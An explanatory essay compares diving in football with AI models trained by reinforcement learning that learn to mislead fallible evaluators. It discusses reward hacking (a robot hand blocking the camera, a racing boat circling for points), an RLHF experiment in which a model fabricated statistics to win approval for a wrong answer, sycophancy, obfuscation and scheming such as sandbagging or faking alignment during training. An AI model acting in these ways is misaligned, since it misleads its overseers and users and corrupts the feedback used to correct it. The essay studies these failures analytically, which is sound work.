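# What rule enforcement in sport teaches about AI systems learning to deceive their evaluators

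## Players, referees and trained models: the comparison and its terms

In most team sports an official decides during play whether someone has broken the rules, and that decision, right or wrong, determines what each side gains or loses. Some players exploit this by pretending to have been fouled or hurt so that the referee punishes the opponent or stops play. This is called simulation or diving in association football, and usually flopping in North American sports. Developers of artificial intelligence face a related problem. They train many AI systems by scoring their output and adjusting the systems so that high-scoring kinds of output become more common, but the people or programs that assign the scores make mistakes. A system trained this way may get better at appearing correct without becoming more accurate. Sport has a long record of people trying to fool fallible officials and of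 attempts to stop them. How much that record applies to AI depends on how similar players and trained models are.

### A penalty and an approved answer

On 18 November 2017, Everton were a goal down to Crystal Palace in the fifth minute when their striker Oumar Niasse ran at the defender Scott Dann and fell. The referee gave a penalty, which Leighton Baines scored. Niasse later scored too, and the match ended 2–2. England's Football Association (FA) sends footage of suspected dives to a former match official, a former manager and a former player, who watch it separately, and it brings a charge only if all three agree. All three agreed in this case. The FA's *Everton's Oumar Niasse to serve two match ban* (2017) reported that a commission rejected Niasse's denial four days after the game and suspended him for two matches for "Successful Deception of a Match Official". Everton kept the goal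 and the draw. The commission accepted that Dann had touched Niasse, but in its written reasons, covered in the BBC's *Oumar Niasse*, it called the contact minimal and normal and found that he had exaggerated its effect.

In an experiment reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, a program that generates text, to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. One question was about redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which are free to read. The correct answer was that this could improve the publications overall. The model instead chose the answer that publishers would end up with more money, and supported it with what looked like quotations and economic statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. Wen and colleagues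 class this statistical evidence as fabricated. A person hired to check the answer had the passage and three minutes to decide, and approved it because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Before this training, the model had picked the same wrong answer but argued for it vaguely and without figures.

This example illustrates a misleading answer well, but it is a poor guide to how often training produces one. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that the passages were cut so short in training that the model could not have worked out the answer to roughly 86 to 88 per cent of questions. The program that scored its arguments was given none of the passage. Under those conditions, a model can learn little beyond how to sound convincing. Their criticism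 is limited to this experiment, and they accept that training on human feedback creates some incentive to mislead.

The referee and the hired checker both had a partial view and little time, and both relied on signs that are often reliable. A player who goes down after contact has often been fouled, and an answer with figures behind it is often right. But the referee's decision gave Everton a penalty, while the checker's approval brought the model no reward, because the checker was testing it after training had ended. During training, the model's scores had come from a program standing in for people like the checker.

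Calling a verdict wrong usually means that better-informed judges with more time would reverse it. In the Niasse case, those judges were experienced people who watched replays from several angles. Everton's caretaker manager, David Unsworth, complained that the FA's procedure "opens it up to opinion, not fact", and he had a point. In the reading experiment, the judges were three to five people who had settled the correct answers without a time limit.

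### What a referee decides

The International Football Association Board (IFAB) writes football's rules. Its *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026) give the referee full authority over the match and let the referee decide according to his or her own opinion. Decisions on facts connected with play, including whether a goal counts, are final, and the referee cannot change a decision to award a free kick or a corner once play has restarted.

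A player who trips, pushes or holds an opponent gives away a direct free kick, which the other side takes from the place of the offence with every opponent at least 9.15 metres from the ball. The kicker may shoot straight at goal, which is a real chance to score from close range, though in midfield the kick mostly gives the team possession and a short rest. If a defender commits the same offence inside his own penalty area, the marked zone in front of his goal, the attackers get a penalty kick instead, a shot from eleven metres with only the goalkeeper in the way. Most penalties go in, and football matches have few goals, so a referee's decision to award one can decide the result.

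Referees use cards to punish individual players. A yellow card is a caution and has no immediate effect, but a second one in the same match brings a red. A player shown a red card must leave the field and cannot be replaced, so his team plays on with one player fewer. A fall can therefore win a kick and also get an opponent carded, for instance when the referee believes that a defender has pulled down an attacker who was about to score. Simulation is itself punished with a yellow card if the referee recognises it.

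In general, an outfield player whose injury stops play must now stay off the field for one minute after the restart. The rule does not apply if the referee has shown the opponent a card for the foul that caused the injury. A player who feigns an injury may therefore leave the team a player short for a minute or at full strength, depending on how the referee thinks the injury happened.

### What the video assistant may review

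The video assistant referee (VAR) is a match official who watches the broadcast footage in a separate room and can speak to the referee by radio. The referee must decide first, as if there were no video. The VAR then checks every possible goal, penalty and direct red card, usually without the players noticing, and recommends a review only if the footage suggests a "clear and obvious error" or a "serious missed incident". The referee can look at the replay on a screen beside the pitch or rely on the VAR's description, with no time limit, and makes the final decision either way.

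Under the "clear and obvious" standard, the VAR judges only whether the referee's decision was plainly wrong, not what the best decision would have been. If a fall in the penalty area is a close call, the VAR leaves the referee's decision in place, whether it was to award a penalty or to play on. Two identical falls can therefore lead to opposite results, and the VAR can be correct to leave both alone.

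Most reviews concern four matters: goals, including any foul by the attacking side in the build-up; penalties; direct red cards; and mistaken identity, where the referee has shown a card to the wrong player. FIFA, football's world governing body, announced that IFAB had extended this list for 2026/27. The VAR may now also check a red card that follows from a clearly incorrect second yellow, and a card shown to a player on the wrong team. Competitions may add corner kicks if the check causes no delay. The VAR still may not review an ordinary free kick in midfield or whether a first yellow card was deserved.

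That last exclusion caused a dispute at the 2026 World Cup. In the match between the United States and Paraguay, the referee booked the American defender Tim Ream for a challenge on Miguel Almirón. Replays showed no contact, according to The Independent's *Why did VAR overturn Tim Ream's yellow card during USA v Paraguay?* (2026). After a check for "mistaken identity", the referee cancelled Ream's card and booked Almirón for simulation. The same thing happened in a quarter-final. The Emirati news outlet Aletihad reported that the referee first booked Argentina's Leandro Paredes for a foul on Switzerland's Breel Embolo, then booked Embolo instead after the VAR said there had been no foul. Embolo had to leave the field, and Argentina beat ten-man Switzerland 3–1 in extra time.

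On 27 July, IFAB's *Circular no. 34* (2026) limited reviews of a first yellow card to identifying who committed the penalised offence; officials may not change the offence itself. The circular described the World Cup practice as "well received" but barred its use until IFAB finishes reviewing the VAR protocol, which STV News had reported would take two years. FIFA insisted that its officials had acted correctly, according to beIN Sports' *FIFA defends VAR decisions at the 2026 World Cup* (2026). For now, the VAR again cannot act against a player who dives to get an opponent a first yellow card.

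### How a model learns from verdicts

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and samples from them, so it can answer the same question in different ways. Those probabilities are its policy. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an answer, an evaluator (a person or program) gives it a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers that received higher rewards more likely. This cycle typically repeats many thousands of times. It works whether or not the model represents the fact that it is being judged. The evaluator's role corresponds to that of the referee in football.

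Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on human judgements. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps. First, people compare or rate a sample of the model's outputs. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, often with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Developers use a reward model because asking people to judge every output would cost too much. The reward model picks up the weaknesses of the people whose judgements it learns to predict, and it can add its own errors.

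Casper and colleagues cite one case that involves no language. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using the judgements of people who saw only a flat image of the scene. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it. The two movements looked the same in the image, so they earned the same approval. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want.

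For some tasks, developers can replace human judgement with an automated grader, a program that checks outputs by a fixed procedure. Wen and colleagues did this when they trained a model to write programs. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, which ran the program on some input and compared the result with the correct one. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, but in training it received full reward for passing the two easiest, so a program that failed nearly every other test could receive the same reward as a correct one. Wen and colleagues designed this reward to resemble human checking. In a pilot study, people asked to judge programs often relied on simple tests of their own, an average of 2.4 per program.

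### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a verdict that rewards something that didn't deserve it, such as a free kick for a dive or approval of a wrong answer. A false negative withholds a deserved reward, as when a referee lets play continue after a real foul or an evaluator rejects a correct answer.

The rate of false positives depends on what they are divided by. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a referee sees 20 dives and 80 real fouls in a season and gives free kicks for 10 of the dives and 60 of the fouls. Only one free kick in seven went to a diver, but half of all dives succeeded, and the second figure is more useful to a player deciding whether to dive. Wen and colleagues use this second measure, defining the false positive rate as the share of wrong answers that people approved. The referee also missed a quarter of the real fouls. A player who stays on his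 feet after a real foul and gets nothing has a reason to exaggerate the next one by falling.

### The argument in four premises

The case for reading AI training in the light of sport rests on four premises.

1. The reward follows the verdict and not the fact. Everton had their penalty because the referee gave it. In RLHF, as Casper and colleagues put it, the reward model learns from human approval and not from the truth, so a model can gain from any gap between what is good and what people rate as good.

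2. Judges err in predictable ways. Some error is random, meaning that nothing the judged party can observe or influence predicts it. Other error is systematic: it leans the same way under recognisable conditions, as when a checker trusts an answer because it contains statistics. Only systematic error can be exploited.

3. Agents under competitive or training pressure come to repeat whatever triggers those errors. A footballer may plan a fall, copy one or drift into the habit. For a model it is enough that some outputs happen to set off a favourable error, earn more reward and so become more frequent.

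4. Closer watching reduces such behaviour but also moves it. When officials see more, they catch more offences (the monitoring effect), and players who expect to be caught commit fewer (the deterrence effect). Some offending, however, shifts to places, times or forms that the officials watch less, which is displacement.

The conclusion from these premises is that a trained model should be expected to mislead a fallible evaluator unless something prevents it. "Mislead" here means only to cause a false belief; whether that counts as deception depends on the definition. The expectation comes from the premises about rewards, errors and pressure. The premise about closer watching concerns prevention, since a developer who improves the evaluator in one place would also have to check the places left unimproved. Misleading can also be prevented without closer watching, because on some tasks correct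 answers may be the easiest to get approved, and training for approval then also favors correctness.

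## What counts as deceiving a judge

Football's Law 12, as it appears in The FA's *Laws of the Game & FA Rules*, requires the referee to show a yellow card to a player who "attempts to deceive the referee", for example "by feigning injury or pretending to have been fouled". An attempt is enough, so a player who dives commits the offence even if the dive wins nothing. The FA's charge against Oumar Niasse, however, applied only to successful deception.

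IFAB's *Football Terms*, the glossary to the Laws, defines deceiving as misleading or tricking the referee into an incorrect decision or punishment "which benefits the deceiver and/or their team". It lists confusing an opponent separately, as feinting, and the Laws allow some kinds of it, such as a winger leaning left and then running right to fool a defender.

### Five ways to gain from a referee's limits

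Diving is one of several ways players profit from what referees cannot see or punish. Only some of these depend on the referee believing something false.

| What the player does | Example | What the referee wrongly believes | Response under the Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a false signal | Falls with no contact | An opponent committed a foul | Yellow card, if the referee recognises it |
| Exaggerates | Collapses after a light push | The contact was harder than it was | Yellow card, if the referee judges it an attempt to deceive |
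| Conceals | Handles the ball or pulls a shirt out of the referee's view | No offence took place | Punishment for the hidden offence, if an official sees it |
| Breaks a rule openly and accepts the price | Pulls down an attacker who is running clear | Nothing | Free kick or penalty, usually with a card |
| Uses a gap in the rules | Gets round a ban by a route that its wording leaves open | Nothing | None, until the rule-makers close the gap |

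Exaggeration does not fit well with IFAB's glossary, which defines simulation as creating a false impression that something has occurred "when it has not". In Niasse's case there was some contact, but the commission still found that he had deceived the referee. Exaggerating the force of a challenge matters because the Laws set the punishment by severity. A careless trip gives the other team a free kick, a reckless one adds a yellow card, and one with excessive force brings a red. A player who deserves only a free kick for a careless trip can therefore get his opponent wrongly booked by making the trip look reckless.

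A professional foul is one a player commits openly, accepting the punishment. A defender who has lost an attacker near the halfway line grabs his shirt because a free kick and a yellow card hurt the defender's team less than the likely goal. The referee sees exactly what happened. The rule-makers' main remedy is harsher punishment. Stopping a promising attack usually brings a yellow card, and denying an obvious chance to score usually brings a red, though the red becomes a yellow if the referee awards a penalty kick and the defender was trying to play the ball.

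The best-known gap in the rules concerned passes back to the goalkeeper. After IFAB stopped goalkeepers from handling a ball that a team-mate had deliberately kicked to them, players began using the head, chest or knee to get round the ban. Even a referee who saw the trick clearly could not punish it until 1993, when, according to Ask Soccer Referee's *Clarifying "Trickery"*, IFAB outlawed it.

Fans often treat all of this as one craft. In *The Changing Art of "Housery" in The Age of VAR*, Sotamaa and Paul (2024) use the British slang term "housery" for a range of conduct that includes time-wasting, finding loopholes and hoodwinking officials. The grouping makes sense for a study of football culture, but it hides the fact that different kinds of conduct need different remedies. Giving the referee a better view can expose a fake or a hidden offence, but it does nothing about a professional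 foul, which calls for a stiffer penalty, or a loophole, which calls for a new rule.

### Deception with and without intent

Philosophers traditionally define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false (*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). The deceiver need not state anything. In one of Kant's examples, someone packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief, and a player who stages a fall can deceive a referee in the same way. But the attempt has to succeed, so a diver whom the referee ignores has deceived nobody. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intention.

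Two amendments to this definition matter for judges. Some philosophers say that a person can deceive someone by persuading them of a falsehood he has no belief about either way. On this view, a man who has no idea of a bridge's condition deceives his friend if he persuades her that it is safe when it is dangerous. Others extend the definition to preventing someone from correcting a false belief they already hold. A defender who hides a shirt pull would then be deceiving the referee, who already believes that play is fair, by preventing him from finding out otherwise.

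Biologists who study animal signals need a definition of deception that doesn't require intention. Some female fireflies imitate the flashes of another species and eat the males that respond, and we need not assume that they plan this. *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans* (David, Condon and colleagues, 2011) applies this approach to football, defining deception as an individual benefiting from signalling false information to a receiver. In a dive, the player is the signaller, the referee is the receiver, the false signal is a fall that mimics one caused by an illegal tackle, and the benefit is a free kick.

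Football's rule differs from both definitions. It punishes failed attempts to deceive, which neither definition counts as deception. IFAB's glossary also includes the benefit that the biologists require and the philosophers do not.

In practice, David and colleagues also relied on intention. Their observer, working from televised matches, counted a fall as a dive if the player was intentionally mimicking the effects of a tackle after "minimal or no contact". This requires a judgement about the player's mind, which the biological definition was supposed to avoid. The criterion also puts false signals and exaggeration in one category, so their counts of dives cannot show which is more common.

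### Whether intention is visible

A referee can apply a rule about intent only if intent shows in some way. *Tackling diving* (Morris and Lewis, 2010) tested whether it does in three studies of players who exaggerate the effect of a tackle.

In the first, more than 300 people watched four-second clips of tackles from televised matches, each shown twice at normal speed. According to Medical Xpress' *Red card for faking footballers* (2009), which carried the University of Portsmouth's account of the research, the viewers largely agreed on which players meant to deceive, which did not, and which cases were unclear. Their agreement doesn't prove they were right, because 300 people can share the same wrong impression.

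The second study dealt with that problem by using falls where the researchers knew what the player intended. More than 30 experienced amateur footballers acted out a scenario from an FA coaching manual, in which attackers dribbled past approaching defenders. Morris and Lewis told the attackers to exaggerate the effects of the tackles to varying degrees. Nearly 50 observers then judged whether each player was faking and by how much, and their judgements matched the players' intentions. *How do we spot diving?* (2010), a blog post about the research, adds that people who knew a lot about football did no better than people who knew little, though knowing the game is not the same as being trained as a referee.

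For the third study, Morris and Lewis went frame by frame through 20 genuine fouls and 20 blatant dives. They found four signs of a dive:

- The player takes one or more controlled strides after the tackle before he falls.
- He travels or rolls further than the force of the tackle would carry him.
- He clutches a part of the body that the opponent did not hit.
- He throws both arms up with the palms open, chest out, head back and legs bent at the knee, a pose that Morris and Lewis call the archer's bow.

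Morris regards the archer's bow as unique to faked falls, because someone who is really falling puts his arms down to cushion the landing or out to the side for balance. Signs from the list appeared only once in a genuine foul. But the researchers had chosen dives they agreed were blatant, which would be expected to look different from fouls, so we can't infer much about skilful dives from the result. The amateurs in the second study may also have been easier to read than professionals with a match to win. In the paper's abstract, Morris and Lewis conclude only that deceptive intentions are "to a degree manifest in behavior". The evidence fits that conclusion better than Morris's stronger claim in the press release, where he called both arms above the shoulder "a clear indication of deception".

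The pose may give players away, but Morris thinks they use it because they need histrionics to get the referee's attention. If he is right, the same gesture could help persuade a referee who gets one look from a distance, but make anyone who sees the replay less likely to believe the player.

### Four hard cases

In the 1986 World Cup quarter-final, Argentina's Diego Maradona jumped for the ball with England's goalkeeper, Peter Shilton, and punched it into the net. The referee took it for a header and gave the goal. This is deception on either definition, since Maradona knew what he had done, wanted the referee to believe something else and gained a goal by it. At first he only concealed the punch, but he later recalled telling his team-mates to embrace him so that the referee would not disallow the goal, which added a false signal. Under today's Law 12, a referee who saw the punch could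 show a yellow card without deciding whether Maradona had tried to deceive, because handling the ball in an attempt to score is a separate yellow-card offence.

Deceiving a judge does not always break the rules. In baseball, the umpire calls a strike if a pitch the batter does not swing at passes through an imaginary zone over home plate. Where a human makes that call, a catcher can receive a pitch just outside the zone so smoothly that it looks like a strike. This is called pitch framing. The catcher intends the umpire to believe something false, and his team benefits, but baseball treats it as a legal skill. Catchers use the same movement on real strikes so that the umpire does not miss them, and then it deceives nobody about where the ball went. Similarly, a confident, well-organised answer is misleading only if it is wrong or more confident than the evidence allows.

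The two definitions disagree about a footballer who falls at light contact from habit. Perhaps he learned as a boy that falling wins free kicks, and now he falls without deciding to. On the traditional definition, he misleads the referee but doesn't deceive him, because he doesn't intend to cause a false belief. On the biological definition, he deceives the referee if his falls give a false impression and win free kicks. A referee would struggle to tell him from a player who planned the fall, and so would the observer in the study by David and colleagues. He is also the footballer who most resembles a trained model, because past rewards shaped his behaviour and we can explain it without assuming a plan.

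The last case is a fouled player who could have stayed on his feet but goes down so that the referee will notice. The rules give him a reason to, because IFAB defines holding as an offence only if it impedes the opponent's movement, and a player who struggles on may not look impeded. The Dutch striker Robin van Persie, quoted in the blog post, admitted exaggerating a tackle but thought that a player who has felt a push is entitled to show it to the referee. "I don't think that's really cheating," he said. He has a point if the free kick was due anyway, because the referee then makes the right decision, though he does so because he thinks the push was harder than it was. Under IFAB's glossary, deception requires an incorrect decision, so by that standard the player has not deceived the referee. The defence fails if the exaggeration also gets the opponent a card he did not deserve.

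This player is also hard to fit into the biological account. David and colleagues treat a fall after a tackle as a reliable cue because opponents force tackles on players, who cannot choose to produce them. But many players can choose whether to fall, and one who chooses to go down after a real foul sends a signal that is partly true.

### A formal definition for AI systems

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of research on the subject, build a definition for AI systems on the biological one. At time *t*, a signaller sends a signal *Y*. The receiver forms a belief *X* and then takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

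1. *A* brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
2. *A* is a rational response for a receiver who believes *X*, allowing for the receiver's limits.
3. *X* differs from what the signaller believes, even if *X* happens to be true.

Chen and colleagues want a definition that makes no claims about a model's intentions. But their third condition assumes that the model has beliefs, which are nearly as hard to establish as intentions. Elsewhere in the survey they refer to false beliefs, and they define sustained deception by how far the receiver's beliefs differ from reality. These tests can give different results.

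In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, the checker who approved the model's wrong answer held a belief that was in fact false. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the passages were usually cut too short for the model to work out the right answer, so there is little reason to think it believed an answer other than the one it gave. Under the third condition as written, it probably did not deceive the checker about the answer.

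It is also hard to say what the model gained in that experiment, because the checker's approval earned it nothing. The sensible reading is that the model produced this argument because similar ones had earned it reward during training, much as the firefly's flash persists because it helped earlier fireflies get food.

A model can also produce falsehoods without deceiving anyone. Language models sometimes hallucinate, for example by making up a reference because they lack the real one, and a user may happen to be impressed. Chen and colleagues would call this deception only if the falsehood became more likely as it became more useful to the model, it recurred reliably in similar situations, and controlled experiments showed that it changed what receivers believe and do. The same test applies to the footballer who falls from habit. If he falls more readily where a free kick is worth more, the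 rewards are shaping his habit, whatever he is thinking at the time.

### Which AI behaviours resemble diving

Reward hacking doesn't always deceive anyone. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, and it learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Chen and colleagues count this as a kind of signalling, with the scoring system as the receiver. That seems too broad, since the game added up the points correctly and had no false belief about the race. The boat is more like the footballers who headed the ball back to their goalkeeper. The simulated robot hand that moved in front of the object is more like diving, because the people watching believed it was grasping the object.

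Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. The user often holds the false belief already, and the model helps to maintain it. This counts as deception under the extended philosophical definition only if the model does it intentionally. Sport offers little guidance here, because a player who dives fakes a foul for the referee, whereas a sycophantic model works out the user's opinion and repeats it.

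Misleading persuasion is making a wrong answer look right. Chen and colleagues describe a form called obfuscation, in which fluent, technical and authoritative text hides misinformation. This is the closest counterpart to diving and exaggeration, because the model supplies the signs that a sensible judge relies on. Evidence from sport about which signs referees trust, and how players respond to rewards and closer watching, is most useful here. It is also somewhat relevant to reward hacking that exploits an evaluator's limited view.

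Scheming is the deliberate pursuit of hidden goals. A scheming model might do badly on a test to conceal what it can do, or behave as its developers want during training so that they don't change its other goals. Because scheming is intentional, a definition based only on benefits cannot identify it. Morris and Lewis could study intention by telling players what to do and comparing their falls with the way bodies naturally fall. A model has no bodily reflexes to compare its behavior with. Some researchers look instead at the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Chen and colleagues are unsure whether this reveals genuine intentions.

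Footballers deceive referees on purpose, but their goal is no secret. Everybody knows they want to win, and they wanted to before the match began. Studying them therefore cannot show whether training would lead a model to scheme, by giving it goals of its own that it then hides.

### Verdicts that settle and verdicts that estimate

The FA's *The Referee*, the text of Law 5, makes the referee's decisions on the facts of play final, including "the result of the match". IFAB also asks everyone, in its *Notes and Modifications*, to remember that referees "are human and will make mistakes". Both can hold because a decision settles the score without changing what happened. Maradona used his hand, but the goal counted, so Argentina's 2–1 win is the only true score.

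An evaluator's approval is similarly final, but only in fixing the reward. It doesn't make the answer true. A program that contains a serious error will still crash after an evaluator approves it. Approval is an estimate of something outside the training process, and developers care about it only because they expect it to track what they want. If someone asks for a joke that will amuse her, though, her own reaction comes close to settling whether the model succeeded.

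Everton's undeserved penalty helped Everton and hurt Crystal Palace, but the referee had no stake in the result. When an AI evaluator approves a wrong answer, the mistake hurts the developer who was relying on the evaluator and the people who later use the model. The developer therefore has a strong interest in finding the error. With a better evaluator, the developer can also rescore old answers and train the model again, whereas the FA could suspend Niasse but the match stayed a draw.

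## When a dive pays: costs, rewards and what players do

Oumar Niasse's fall against Crystal Palace won Everton a penalty and got him banned for two matches. Few divers are banned, and many win nothing. Whether a dive is worth it depends on how likely each outcome is and how much it matters to the player's team, and economists have a standard way of setting this out.

### The payoff condition

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders need not have different motives from other people, because a difference in costs and benefits is enough. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

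*EU* = *q* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *q*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *q* is the chance of conviction (Becker's own letter for it is *p*), *Y* is what the offender gains, *f* is the punishment converted into money, and *U* measures how much satisfaction a given sum brings. A rise in either *q* or *f* lowers the expected utility and so should reduce offending.

Becker did not think his model required perfect knowledge or very fast calculation, so it can also cover the player who dives out of habit.

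In Becker's formula, the offender collects *Y* whether or not a court convicts him. A diver gets nothing unless the referee gives him the foul, so the condition for a dive needs two probabilities:

- *p* is the chance that the referee wrongly awards a foul, and *B* is what the award is worth.
- *q* is the chance that the referee punishes the dive, and *S* is what the punishment costs.
- *C* is the value of the chance that the player gives up by falling.

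A dive pays when

*p* × *B* > *q* × *S* + *C*

The player loses *C* whatever the referee decides, because he is on the ground. The referee may ignore the fall, so *p* and *q* can add up to much less than 1. The examples below count everything in goals, which treats a goal as equally valuable at any point in a match. This is a simplification, since a team leading 3–0 gains little from a fourth goal.

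For an attacker in the penalty area who has already lost control of the ball, *C* is zero. Players scored 77.9 per cent of the 7,872 penalties recorded in *Stop Guessing* (Bransen, Janssen and Davis, 2025), so *B* is about 0.78 goals. This is slightly low for a penalty during a match, because the records include shoot-outs. In a larger European sample, Vollmer, Schoch and Brandes (2024), in *Penalty shoot-outs are tough, but the alternating order is fair*, found that players scored about 81 per cent of penalties during league matches and 84 per cent during cup matches, but only 75 per cent in shoot-outs.

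If *p* is one third, the share of dives that referees rewarded in the study by David and colleagues, the expected gain is 1/3 × 0.78 = 0.26 goals. If referees punish one dive in ten, the punishment has to be as bad for the diver's team as losing 0.26 ÷ 0.1 = 2.6 goals to cancel that gain. The two teams in a football match typically score fewer than three goals between them, and a yellow card does far less harm than losing 2.6 goals.

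| Chance of punishment (*q*) | Cost needed to deter (*S*), in goals |
|---|---|
| 2% | 13 |
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 |

Only the product of *q* and *S* matters here, so doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling its severity. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts tend to think the chance matters more. In his model, that is true only if offenders like taking risks.

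The least reliable number in the example is *p*. The one-third figure comes from dives all over the pitch, many of which could win only an ordinary free kick, and referees rewarded a smaller share of dives closer to the goal under attack. If only one dive in ten wins a penalty, the expected gain drops to 0.078 goals. At the same 10 per cent risk, a punishment that sets the team back 0.78 goals would be enough to offset that gain. This is still a lot for a yellow card, but it is no longer absurd.

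The scoring chance a player gives up by diving can matter more than the punishment. *In defense of the diving status quo*, an article from the football analytics company StatsBomb, considers a forward knocked off balance by a defender just as he is about to shoot. If he stays on his feet, his chance is worth perhaps 0.1 goals. A penalty is worth up to 0.8, so, ignoring any punishment, falling is the better choice if it wins a penalty more than about 13 per cent of the time. The 0.1 is reasonable, given that Bransen and colleagues put the success rate of open-play shots at 12 per cent. A forward with a clear run at goal gives up a better chance by falling. If he would score four times in ten, he needs a better than even chance of winning the penalty for falling to be worthwhile.

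Sabag, Lidor and colleagues (2020), in *To dive or not to dive in the penalty area?*, studied this choice in 160 matches from Israel's Division 1. Expert referees classified 339 falls after contact in the penalty area as knockdowns by an opponent, dives or stumbles. They also judged 212 cases in which the attacker felt contact and played on. Diving partly succeeded in raising the chance of a penalty, but it ended the player's own attack and put him at risk of a yellow card. Sabag and colleagues reached no clear answer on whether diving was worth it.

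### 169 dives in sixty matches

David and colleagues tested whether players dive more when they stand to gain more. One observer watched ten televised matches from each of six leading professional leagues, using replays, slow motion and several camera angles, and classified each fall as a dive or the result of contact with an opponent. The observer counted 169 dives and 2,633 contact falls, or roughly three dives and 44 contact falls per match.

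Referees gave a free kick for 33 per cent of the dives and 45 per cent of the contact falls. Many tackles that bring a player down are legal, so the second figure does not mean that referees missed more than half of the fouls.

Referees punished none of the 169 divers. If every dive carried the same independent risk of punishment, a run like that would be unlikely with a risk much above 2 per cent, and at 2 per cent the punishment in the worked example would have to be equivalent to losing 13 goals. Referees did penalise a few players whose falls the observer considered genuine, giving seven free kicks against them and booking two. These cases are too rare to show that honest falls were riskier than dives, but they do show that harsher punishment would also hit players whom referees wrongly take for divers.

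Dives became more frequent towards the opponents' goal. David and colleagues divided the pitch into six zones and, after adjusting for zone size, found that players dived about twice as often in the zone closest to the opponents' goal as in any zone in their own half. This fits the payoff condition, because a dive near the opponents' goal can win a penalty or a dangerous free kick, while a defender who dives near his own goal and isn't given a free kick may leave an attacker free to shoot.

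However, referees rewarded a smaller share of dives near the opponents' goal. David and colleagues concluded that players did not seem to take their chances of success into account. That doesn't follow, because *p* × *B* can rise while *p* falls if *B* grows enough. If a free kick in midfield is worth 0.02 goals and half of the dives there succeed, the average dive there gains 0.01 goals. A dive in the penalty area that succeeds only one time in ten gains almost eight times as much.

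Players also dived most when the score was level, less when losing and least when winning. The model predicts this pattern because a goal matters most in a level match. But every match starts level and many stay level for a long time, which David and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the pattern. They found no significant difference in diving between the early and late parts of matches.

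The evidence on the referee's distance is indirect, because the researchers did not record where the referee stood. They assumed that he spent most of the match near the middle of the pitch. Falls there were about three times as likely to win a free kick as falls in the two penalty areas. Referees also rewarded a significantly smaller share of dives than of contact falls in the middle, but the difference was not significant in the penalty areas. A closer referee may therefore be better at telling dives from contact falls. But a foul given in a penalty area can decide the match, so referees may simply be more reluctant to give one there.

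David and colleagues found no significant relationship between the referee's usual distance from a zone and how often players dived there. If players were exploiting his distance, they should have dived more where he was usually far away. The University of Queensland's press release about the study, *UQ research blows whistle on deceptive sporting behaviour* (2011), still said that people are most deceptive when the risk of detection is low. The support for that claim came from the comparison of leagues.

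The six leagues ranked in the same order by how often players dived and by the share of dives that referees rewarded. Two unrelated rankings of six leagues have a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly. David and colleagues had predicted the opposite, at least from match to match. In nature, a deceptive signal usually works less well as it becomes more common, because receivers learn to distrust it.

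Robbie Wilson, one of the researchers, said in the release that players dived more where referees were more likely to reward it. The release presented lax refereeing as the cause, and it may be. But players in a league with a lot of diving could also get better at it by practising and copying each other, and would then fool referees more often. Or referees in some leagues may give free kicks for very light contact, which would reward dives and also make going down a sensible habit for players who really have been pushed. Observing six leagues once each is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Watching the same players before and after a change in refereeing would give better evidence.

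The release also quotes Gwendolyn David calling punishment the most effective way to control deception. Her data cannot confirm this, because they include no punished dives to compare with unpunished ones.

All of these findings depend on one observer's judgment. When the observer looked again at ten falls from each match, they gave every dive the same label as before, but this shows only that the labels were consistent, and no second observer checked them. The errors are probably mostly missed dives, because a dive good enough to fool someone with slow-motion replays would have been recorded as a contact fall. Such dives are also the most likely to fool a referee, so both the number of dives and their success rate may be higher than the study suggests. David and colleagues also withheld the leagues' names for ethical reasons, so nobody can compare the results with each league's instructions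 to its referees.

### Injuries that arrive when a team is winning

A player can gain by staying down even if he wins no free kick. When his team is ahead late in a match, a stoppage may leave the opponents less time to score, although the referee is supposed to add the lost time at the end. It also breaks up their attacks, which added time doesn't undo.

Derbyshire, Angel and Bushell (2016), in *When Pain Brings Gain*, looked for this in 183 matches from the 2008 European Championship, the 2010 World Cup and the English Premier League. They counted minor injuries, defined as those that stopped play but did not lead to a substitution or make the player miss later training or matches. For each fifteen-minute period, they compared the team that would benefit from a delay with the team that would not. A team in the lead counted as benefiting. If the score was level, the team that would benefit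 was the one better served by a draw, usually the weaker one. They left out 49 matches in which neither team had much reason to delay at the end, such as those where one side led by three goals.

The two groups had similar numbers of minor injuries throughout the first half and early in the second. Between the 61st and 75th minutes, the teams that stood to benefit had more, but the difference narrowly missed the strict threshold that Derbyshire and colleagues had set because they were making six comparisons. In the last fifteen minutes, the difference was clear (*p* < 0.001, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time) and medium-sized, at 0.64 standard deviations.

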